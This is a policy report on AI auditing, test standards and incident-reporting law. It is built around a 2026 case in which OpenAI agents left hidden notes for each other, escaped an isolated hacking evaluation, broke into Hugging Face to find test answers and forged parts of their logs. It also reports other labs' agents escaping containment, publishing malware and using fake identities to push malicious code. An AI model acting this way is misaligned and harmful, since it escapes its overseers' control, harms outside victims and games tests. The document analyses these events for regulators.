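### California's two audit bills

California has considered rules for AI auditors in two connected bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 would set up a public register of auditors. In the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyzes, auditors could have no financial interest in a company they audit apart from the fee. They could not audit a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, or take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. These rules would close part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, but the company would still pay the auditor, who might want to keep it as a customer.

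AB 1405 would cover only audits that another California law requires. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reviewed the second bill in July 2026, California had enacted no law requiring independent AI audits, so the register would at first have covered no audits. The 2025 version would also have required the auditor to give its report to the company and keep confidential information secret, except in cases such as official inquiries. Companies might learn a good deal from such audits, but legislators would learn little unless another law required publication.

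SB 813 would create a commission to write the standards that auditors apply. Its seven members would include two from companies that develop or use AI, an academic expert on AI safety, and representatives of workers and civil society. The commission would write a minimum standard for judging whether an AI system complied with state law, and an advanced standard for judging whether the system's risks were appropriate to its purpose and to the harm it could do. The advanced standard would go much further than the Illinois audits, which check only whether a company kept its own promises.

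An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. The July 2026 version had no such protection and would not make a company liable merely for missing one of the commission's standards. The Senate had passed the bill 31 to 7, but it would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. Technology trade associations opposed both bills.

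The Business Software Alliance, one of these associations, argues that AI auditing is too immature for mandatory audits of private companies because it lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. Cotra wants much more outside scrutiny and considers auditing and verification valuable, but she shares some of that worry. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute.

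Their point counts most strongly against certifying that a model is safe. An auditor can already check many narrower facts, such as how many trials the company ran, which version of the model it tested, and whether it left out unfavorable runs. Someone with access to the records could answer these questions without settling a scientific dispute. Such audits would make the published results considerably more useful, because officials could rely on the numbers and concentrate on interpreting them.

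Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for public reviews of risk reports is more ambitious. According to the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the evaluator would read the developer's unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then state publicly where it disagreed with the developer and whether the redactions were justified. It could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to criticize. That freedom to publish is the proposal's main advantage over the 2025 version of AB 1405 for a legislature that wants to learn.

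### The cost of a standard test

If every developer had to run the same test, officials could compare the results, but developers would also have a reason to train their models to pass it. Banning the release of any model that scored above 20% would make that reason much stronger. Within a year or two, a low score might mean that a model was safe, that its developer had trained it on similar questions, or that the model had learned to recognize the test.

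Tests also go out of date as models improve. The easier virology test may have stopped distinguishing between models once they reached o3's level. If so, a legislature that had written it into law in early 2025 would have been requiring an outdated test within months. SB 813 would require the commission to review its standards at least once a year, which is frequent for a government but still slow relative to how quickly models improve.

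Keeping a test's questions secret protects the test for longer but makes it harder for outsiders to judge. A government institute could hold the questions, replace some of them regularly and let a few independent experts inspect them. It could also test the same models on both the old and new versions for one round before retiring the old one. If several models scored 20 points lower on the new version, readers would know that the test had become harder.

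A standard can also narrow what people look for. The *Evaluation Cards* paper acknowledges that a single reporting system could crowd out other approaches, and that its concept of a complete evaluation comes from research that overrepresents English and the most advanced models.

It is safer to standardize what developers report about a test than to standardize the test itself. Officials will want to know the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the uncertainty whatever the test questions are, and a developer can't train a model to do better on these details, as it can with the questions. Evaluators and governments already largely agree on what to report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department and government testing bodies in several other countries, asks for much the same details as STREAM. A state could require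 these details now, and most are plain facts of the kind that courts have been more willing to let governments demand. A limit on a model's score would need a test that has proved reliable over several generations of models, and no test of catastrophic risk has yet done so.

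## Did incident reporting work when serious incidents came?

California's duty to report critical safety incidents had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The case was a fair test of the duty because a developer's own models had attacked another company, and the victim did not know at first whose models they were. The public eventually learned a great deal about the attack, but almost none of it through the law.

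### From a message board to another company's servers

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards its customers encounter and confined the models to isolated computers without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service. On May 26, one of the agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviors in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant the behaviors were.

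On July 4 the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Hacking tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

Many of the agents were stuck on a test called ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents went looking for the answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11 and then ran code on dozens of its servers. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it, so the attack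 did nothing for their scores.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform. It had told law enforcement and did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI later added that its agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. The attack caused no known injuries, and OpenAI says it did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

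OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, eight days after the break-in. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on July 21 the company told Hugging Face and the public. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI chose when to release further detail. On July 24 it promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction, and OpenAI released what Fortune (2026) describes as a seven-bullet update. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI published its full account on August 26, five weeks after its admission.

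That account contains evidence a legislator could use, because it identifies a specific kind of internal work that was not monitored. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

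The reason nobody acted on the signs in May is less clear. METR and Redwood Research published their independent findings the same day, but the terms of their investigation excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies, so the public has only the company's explanation.

### A summer of similar cases

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's admission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lemieux and Abouzeid count four incidents at Anthropic. Its Claude models, which had been told they had no internet access, reached real systems during hacking exercises. In one case a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed.

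The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests from July 25 to 28 with internet access deliberately switched on. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some agents created fake identities to try to persuade a real volunteer to accept malicious code into a software project, but the volunteer refused. Because AISI controlled the test, it could repeat the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, which an incident report alone could not have established.

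In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior, according to CBS News. The same month, Reuters linked the company to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, Mission Local reports.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm that did not occur.

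- Access to model weights: the theft or alteration must result in death or bodily injury. The attack injured nobody, so it would not have qualified even if the agents had copied OpenAI's weights.
- Catastrophic harm: the agents' conduct was of a kind the law covers, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the law also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
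- Loss of control: the agents defied OpenAI's restrictions for days, which many people would call a loss of control, but the law again requires death or bodily injury.

The remaining category is deception, which counts only if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

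Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through these conditions in July. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available to solve the task. They thought the last condition was the hardest to satisfy, since the damage was limited and an attempt to cheat on a test seemed far from a mass disaster. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

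The law excludes tests designed to bring out the deception itself, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. Some press accounts still gave the exclusion as the reason the law did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

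The state also concluded that the attack fell outside the law. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The evidence for the opposite reading grew stronger 16 days after Snow spoke. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which largely answers the doubt about deception. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models were reaching capabilities that could allow a real loss of control. A lawyer for the state could argue that these facts demonstrate a materially increased risk. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the forged logs were a small part of the episode and that the agents were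 seeking test answers, so the deception itself demonstrated little about the risk of mass casualties. No court has ruled on the question.

If the definition did apply, OpenAI had to report by about August 4, 15 days after it connected its agents to the attack. The report could have contained little beyond the date and a plain description of the event, and OpenAI's public post of July 21 already contained more than that. The minimal content requirements were therefore a problem as well as the threshold, because officials would have learned little from a report that met the legal minimum that they could not read online.

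State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, believes that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident. He had a political interest in saying so because he was running for Congress on his record, but the bill's audits and wider duties would have given the state more ways to learn of the incident.

### What Europe and New York would have required

OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why the Act did not clearly require OpenAI to do so. Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular purpose and later applied it to general-purpose models without changing it. The only category in that definition that plausibly covers the attack is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property.

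The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The code of practice that OpenAI signed does the same. Neither document binds a court. The guidelines include a model copying out its own weights as an example, from which LawAI infers that a breach can count when the model is the attacker instead of the target. On that reading, OpenAI had five days to report the incident after learning of its models' involvement, which gave it until about July 25.

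The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage, might not have triggered the duty to report by itself. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on July 9, two days before the break-in. A similar attack by internal models alone could go unreported. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about it.

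New York's law would have made little difference had it been in force. Like the Illinois law, it uses California's definition, so whether the incident had to be reported would have depended on the same argument about deception. If the incident met the definition, New York would have required a report within 72 hours, by about July 23, instead of within 15 days.

### How each incident became known

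| Incident | Who made it public | How long it took | What detail emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July | The victim, then OpenAI voluntarily | 5 days after the break-in for the victim, 10 for OpenAI | Extent of access first; full timeline and causes by August 26 |
| Earlier message board and internet access at OpenAI, May | OpenAI voluntarily, at a conference and in its report | Two to three months | Dates, missed warnings |
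| Hijacked German website, May | Journalists at Reuters | More than three months | OpenAI's link to the agents |
| Four Anthropic incidents | Anthropic voluntarily | First disclosures came days after OpenAI's admission | Systems reached, 15 infected computers |
| AISI tests, July | The government institute that ran them | Three months at most | Number of runs and actions, repeat experiments |
| Agents probing public data services for weaknesses, from March | An independent laboratory | Eight months at most | How agents behaved after ordinary searches failed |
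| Six further OpenAI cases | OpenAI voluntarily | Published in September | Separate reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior |

None of these incidents became public through a mandatory report in the United States. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027, so a developer could have filed a report without the public knowing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But the mandate probably produced little, since the state itself considered the Hugging Face attack to be below the reporting threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

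Europe's rules worked somewhat better, because the AI Office heard about the most serious case. It is not known whether the office learned anything beyond what OpenAI was about to publish.

Voluntary disclosure worked better than a pessimist might have expected, but OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the police. A smaller victim with weaker monitoring might never have noticed the attack, and OpenAI might then have made its first public statement much later. The German website fits this pattern, because a news agency revealed OpenAI's role months afterward.

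Victims can also supply evidence that a developer would not think to report. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open model on its own computers. Officials designing rules on safeguards would want to know this, but no American reporting form would have collected it.

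SB 53 helped indirectly, because the failure of its definition gave legislators a concrete case to examine, which is more useful than a general worry that a threshold might be too high. They could have learned this more easily by reading the definition closely, since its harm requirements were clear before the law took effect.

### California goes to court

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September. By October 2, his office had subpoenaed OpenAI for details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

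The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices and pay civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). He also says OpenAI failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents, far more than the public knew about.

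A central dispute will be whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state as calling it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI partly answered this in its August account, which says that the company had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws. In response to criticism of its safeguards, OpenAI has also tightened isolation and internet access, required monitoring of its more capable models during tests, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

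The same account also supports the state's case. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. If agents had already reached the internet in May, a judge may doubt that a second escape in July was a surprise, even if the particular flaws were new.

The subpoena may be more valuable than the penalties to legislators who want evidence. Investigators can demand internal messages and ask employees what they knew in May, which the outside researchers had agreed not to examine. But a lawsuit is a slow way to collect incident data, and a settlement could leave much of it private.

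### What should trigger a report?

A better trigger would let officials learn of dangerous events before anyone is hurt, without requiring the developer to settle a difficult scientific question first. Arnold and Llerena observe that the American laws reverse the proper order by making the report depend on the answer to that question. A company often cannot know whether an event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk until somebody has investigated it, and the report is meant to start that investigation.

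LawAI, where Arnold and Llerena work, has since proposed a list of observable events for California. Governor Newsom has ordered officials there to recommend a wider definition. Under LawAI's proposal, developers would report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure, even if no one was harmed. They would also report near misses and anything else they believed was important to public safety.

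The two OpenAI episodes show how much the choice of trigger matters.

| Trigger | Internet access in May | Hugging Face attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or $1 billion in damage | No | No | Officials learn too late |
| Deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not | Arguable | The developer must judge the risk |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Arguable | Yes | Misses quieter warnings |
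| Circumvention of the developer's controls | Yes | Yes | May cover many trivial events |
| Anything the developer considers important | Only if leaders recognized its importance | Probably | Hard to enforce |

A duty to report circumvention within 15 days would have required OpenAI to file around mid-June, about a month before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials could then have asked how the company planned to contain the problem. This assumes that the team that noticed the behavior would have passed it to someone responsible for reporting, which is the step where OpenAI's process failed. LawAI would therefore also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since a company could otherwise comply with a broad reporting duty while making little effort to find them.

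LawAI would attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of to a "frontier model". The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack may or may not have passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but that makes no difference to a victim. Better training methods will also probably make smaller models just as capable.

### Too many reports for a small office

Broad reporting triggers could produce a very large number of reports. Agents broke the rules in about 8% of runs in AISI's tests. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tests would have some 820 runs to report. The ordinary rate may be much lower, because AISI designed its tests to tempt agents into breaking the rules, but companies also run far more than 10,000 agents.

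The total number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. The Hugging Face attack was a single campaign, but it involved some 700 agents, more than 17,000 recorded events and several victims. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many. Two equally careful companies could therefore report the same events as one incident or as several hundred. A sensible rule would group events with a common cause and have the company state how many agents, runs and victims each group involved.

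Sidhu and colleagues also warn that automated monitors generate many alerts that people must check, and that the industry has no standard scale for deciding which are serious. In one study they cite, people rather than monitors reported 38% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, so developers also need a way for staff and outsiders to raise concerns.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers send an office 10,000 reports a year, 20 of which reveal a serious new danger. A quick screening catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The office would then have 517 reports to investigate, of which 18, or about one in 29, would matter. If each investigation took two working days, five full-time investigators could just keep up, while investigating all 10,000 reports would take about 90. This example suggests that an office could manage the volume with good screening,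 but that a broad reporting duty without any screening would overwhelm it.

To screen incidents well, staff need reports they can sort quickly. Sidhu and colleagues describe two proposals from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) separate harm that has happened from harm that may happen, and tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Dixon and Frase (2025) propose that every report, including those on near misses, cover the type of event, the severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the surrounding context. A report using these categories would show that the Hugging Face attack had limited actual harm and much larger potential harm. An official who sorted reports only by damage would have ranked it near the bottom.

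The potential harm is also the harder entry to fill in consistently, because it depends on the same uncertain judgment about risk that makes SB 53's deception category unreliable. Under SB 53, that judgment determines whether anyone files a report. Here it would affect only how soon somebody reads the report, and the office could change it later.

Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the burden to the event. The most serious cases would need a prompt notice, followed by a full report once the company had contained the problem. Many others could go into a periodic summary. For frontier AI, a workable version might look like this:

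- Within days: a short notice of any autonomous attack on an outside system, theft of weights, or escape from an environment meant to contain the model, followed by a full account of causes and remedies.
- Every quarter: a table of lesser circumventions and near misses, grouped by cause, with a few representative transcripts.
- On request: complete records of any case the office selects, which the company would have to preserve.

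Companies would still classify their own events, and some would put embarrassing ones in the quarterly table. Others might report everything as urgent, either to be safe or to hide a serious case among hundreds of minor ones. The office could discourage both by investigating a random sample of the quarterly entries and comparing its classification with the company's.

California's Office of Emergency Services would need more authority and expertise to run such a system. SB 53 does not authorize the office to order a technical investigation, and the office cannot share an incident report with other developers exposed to the same weakness. LawAI proposes letting it do both, using outside experts and confidential alerts. NASA's aviation program already sends such alerts, so pilots at other airlines can learn of a mistake without repeating it. Under current law, an official who heard in June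 that agents were escaping from OpenAI's test environment could not have passed the report to Anthropic or Meta.

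## Does a duty to disclose discourage developers from looking for danger?

A company can report only the dangers it knows about. Under California's SB 53, the 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident start when the developer discovers it, so a developer that watches its models less closely will have less to report without missing a deadline. A wider reporting duty could make this worse if it made each discovery more burdensome for the developer. Economists have studied the problem since the 1980s, mostly using the example of a seller who can test a product before selling it.

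### Why silence looks bad, and when it doesn't

Sellers may disclose what they know even if no law requires it. Suppose a product is equally likely to cause each buyer 10, 20 or 60 units of harm, and buyers deduct the harm they expect from the price they will pay. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average of 30. Sellers whose products cause 10 or 20 can then get a better price by proving it. Once they have, buyers conclude that anyone still silent is selling the product that causes 60. Economists call this unraveling. The standard references are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and a paper Paul Milgrom published the same year. If AI worked this way, customers would assume that a model without a system card was among the most dangerous, and transparency laws would add little.

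Unraveling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has tested. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) shows that managers can withhold earnings forecasts when investors can't tell whether they have one. In the product example, suppose only half of the sellers have tested. A seller who found a harm of 60 can now stay silent, and buyers won't know whether that seller tested. They will expect a harm of 37.5 from any silent seller, so this seller does much better by staying silent than by disclosing.

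A disclosure law stops sellers from hiding test results in this way, but it also removes buyers' suspicion of sellers who publish nothing. If everyone who has tested must publish the result, buyers know that a silent seller hasn't tested, and they go back to assuming 30. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) showed that sellers may then choose not to test even if testing is free. The same happens in our example. Without the law, a seller who tests can expect buyers to deduct 10, 20 or 37.5, an average of 22.5, while one who doesn't test faces a deduction of 37.5. With the law, both face an average deduction of 30, so a seller gains nothing by testing.

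Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model the more realistic case in which tests cost money and demand depends on price. A seller who must disclose still gains from testing, because it can set a price that suits the actual risk, but it gains less than a seller who may withhold the results. Voluntary disclosure therefore leads companies to learn more about risks, but mandatory disclosure makes better use of what they know, so either can be better for society.

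Their result supports voluntary disclosure of AI risks less than it might seem to. Companies test more under a voluntary regime, but they suppress the bad news, so the extra tests bring the public more good news. That helps shoppers find safe products, but it would not give a legislature early warning of danger.

Companies can also do too much testing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people an excessive incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. In the product example, testing without the law is worth 15 to the seller, but some of that value comes from persuading buyers to pay more than they would if they knew everything. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* is less favorable to mandates when sellers know more than buyers before they investigate. That probably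 describes AI developers, whose engineers often suspect a problem well before anyone has measured it.

### A test that stops being worthwhile

In the basic version of Polinsky and Shavell's model, a product's risk is fixed. An AI developer that finds a danger can often reduce it, so skipping a test does more harm than it would in the model.

Suppose a test costs a company 2 units and has a 10% chance of finding a danger. Finding it early saves the company 50 in damage and repairs. If the company can fix the problem quietly, the test is worth 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3, and the company runs it. But suppose the company must disclose any danger it finds, and the reaction from customers, regulators and lawyers costs it 40. The test is then worth 0.1 × (50 − 40) − 2 = −1, so the company skips it, any danger goes unfixed, and officials learn nothing.

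A penalty of more than 1 for not testing makes the test worthwhile again if officials always notice a skipped test. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 10.

A company that must disclose what it finds, but faces no penalty for skipping the test, will still test if it expects the reaction to cost less than 30. It may also test because it expects somebody else to find the danger. If others would find it with probability *q* and the reaction would again cost 40, not testing has an expected cost of 0.1 × *q* × 40, which exceeds the net cost of testing once *q* is above 25%. So even a company that must disclose what it finds has a reason to look for danger if customers, journalists and employees are watching closely.

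### How AI developers differ from the example

AI developers also test their models for commercial reasons. A company that measures how well a model writes software or finds security flaws learns what it can sell, and the same tests may reveal a danger. If the test in the example also produced product information worth 4, running it would be worth 3 even with the duty to disclose. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, and the company would have wanted those measurements under almost any disclosure law.

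A duty to disclose is more likely to discourage work that has little commercial value. A developer might not search old transcripts for sabotage, or might stop trying to elicit a dangerous ability after the first reassuring score. Readers of a model report would have trouble noticing either.

For the most serious risks, much of the 50 saved would benefit people outside the company. If the company itself would save only 15, the test would be worth −0.5 to it even without a disclosure duty. The company would therefore skip the test with or without a disclosure law, unless somebody required the test or paid for it.

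The cost of the reaction is the hardest number to estimate. It may be far more than 40 for a company about to sell shares, and small for one whose customers take an alarming result as proof that its model is powerful. Developers also have to guess this cost in advance, so one highly publicized investigation may change their estimates more than the text of a statute does.

### Chemical studies and environmental audits

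The Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 American law, has long imposed a duty like the one in the example. A company must immediately inform the EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The original law did not require companies to test every chemical before selling it, so a company that did no research would have nothing to report.

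In 1991 the EPA offered a partial amnesty to companies that searched their files and turned over studies they should have reported. Each company would pay a fixed amount per study, up to $1 million in total. Companies turned over more than 10,000 studies and reports. The duty to report had not stopped them from gathering information about their chemicals, but much of that information had gone unreported for years. Some companies may have read "substantial risk" narrowly, while others may have hoped nobody would ask. The amnesty could uncover only existing studies, so it doesn't show how many studies companies never commissioned.

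Environmental audits, in which a company checks its own compliance with pollution law, raise the same worry. Companies argued that they would audit less if regulators could use the results against them. More than 20 states, starting with Oregon in 1993, responded with audit privileges, which keep the reports out of court, or with immunity from penalties for violations that a company finds, discloses and corrects. The EPA opposed broad privileges because they could hide evidence of wrongdoing. Its 1995 policy instead reduces penalties and lets the agency recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

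In 2008, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to work best when a company also fears getting caught. But disclosures may rise because companies are looking harder for violations or because they are admitting to ones they already knew about, and only the first would address the worry that a duty to disclose discourages testing.

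### Have AI developers looked less?

Some AI developers, such as AI21 Labs, had already become less open before SB 53 took effect.

There is much less evidence that developers have reduced their testing. The case closest to showing a link with regulation is Microsoft's decision to review its safety framework only as often as the law requires, but that decision concerns a document rather than testing. None of these cases links a cut in testing to a disclosure mandate. Such a case would be hard to find, because a company that decides not to run a test has no result to leak and no reason to announce the decision.

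The rest is conjecture, though some of it is plausible. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. They also expect developers to be reluctant to release stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. They give no example of a developer that has held back for this reason, and they judge most of the risks manageable.

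In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue nearly the opposite, that companies have a reason to suppress written evidence of danger when no law requires them to document it. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case in which internal communications about risk counted against a carmaker. If lawyers already tell engineers not to write things down, a duty to document risks may produce more evidence than it deters. But the duty must be to assess and record risks, because a duty to hand over existing documents would give lawyers another reason to advise against creating them.

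An episode from 2026 suggests that one company's disclosure can also make others look harder for problems in their own models. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) recounts that Anthropic didn't discover its own models' breakouts until this review in late July, although the earliest dated to April. Two of the affected organizations had noticed nothing. OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, so the episode isn't evidence about mandates as such, but a published incident report could have the same effect.

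### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with the results of the company's own tests.

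On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its public offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A lawyer at another company could easily conclude that it is safer not to collect such records.

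However, the FTC may not have been responding to the companies' disclosures. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agency official told the New York Post the investigation began before the Hugging Face incident. That doesn't fit well with another Post quote from late September, in which a senior official said the chairman had opened it "a few weeks ago". Meta had also disclosed a breakout, and by October 26 the FTC had not confirmed sending Meta a demand, although the agency said more demands would follow.

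The investigation may also affect outside testers. The FTC planned to request information from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's agents. Such a request is not an accusation, but a small organization would have to pay lawyers to answer it. Developers may also hesitate to show an evaluator anything the evaluator could later have to hand over.

Members of Congress have reacted to disclosures more directly. When Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that it had disrupted a Chinese espionage campaign that used AI, a House committee asked its chief executive to testify within weeks (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack*, 2025). In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the incidents it had disclosed in July. In a second letter, he called its answer "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs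 or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Legislators who want to learn should ask these questions, but a company that had kept quiet about its incidents would not have received them.

Developers still had good reasons to disclose. OpenAI could expect the truth about the Hugging Face attack to become public anyway. An early admission lets a company explain an incident before its critics do. Staff who know about a problem may also report it themselves, with legal protection. Consumer protection law gives companies a reason to test, too, because the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims. A company that calls its model safe without testing it could be in as much trouble as one that tested it and hid the result.

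Developers were still disclosing incidents when the FTC sent its demands, and it is too early to know whether the demands will change that. OpenAI has several reasons to be careful about what it writes next. One is that its account of the Hugging Face attack contains admissions that help California's lawsuit against the company.

The federal government has also combined receiving reports with punishing violations, two jobs that aviation keeps separate. In October, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the task force. California's arrangements are little more reassuring to developers, since the state may share its confidential incident reports with the federal government.

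### Four ways to keep developers looking

Each of the main remedies changes a different number in the example.

| Remedy | When the company in the example would test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | The expected penalty for not testing is above 1 | Companies may run only the tests that officials thought of |
| Confidential reports | The reaction costs less than 30 | The public can't judge the findings or press for changes |
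| Limited immunity | The reaction costs less than 30 | Careless companies may escape punishment |
| Protected outside testers | Outsiders have more than a 25% chance of finding the danger | Some people may misuse the protection, and testers can't reach internal models |

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate what companies find out, it should require them to disclose all of it. Real testing duties are narrower. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. Similarly, if a law required AI developers to test for knowledge of biological weapons, they could miss that a model uses laboratory software well.

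Companies that choose their own tests may choose ones that reveal little. The economics paper *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate, and that a higher standard would produce better information. A workable duty might therefore specify the danger to test for and a minimum effort, such as the number of attempts and a run with the safeguards off, and require developers to report the score instead of a pass or fail. The European Union already has a duty to test, while SB 53 enforces only the testing plans that companies write for themselves. Its maximum penalty of $1 million would also do little to deter a developer that expected an alarming result to cost it hundreds of millions.

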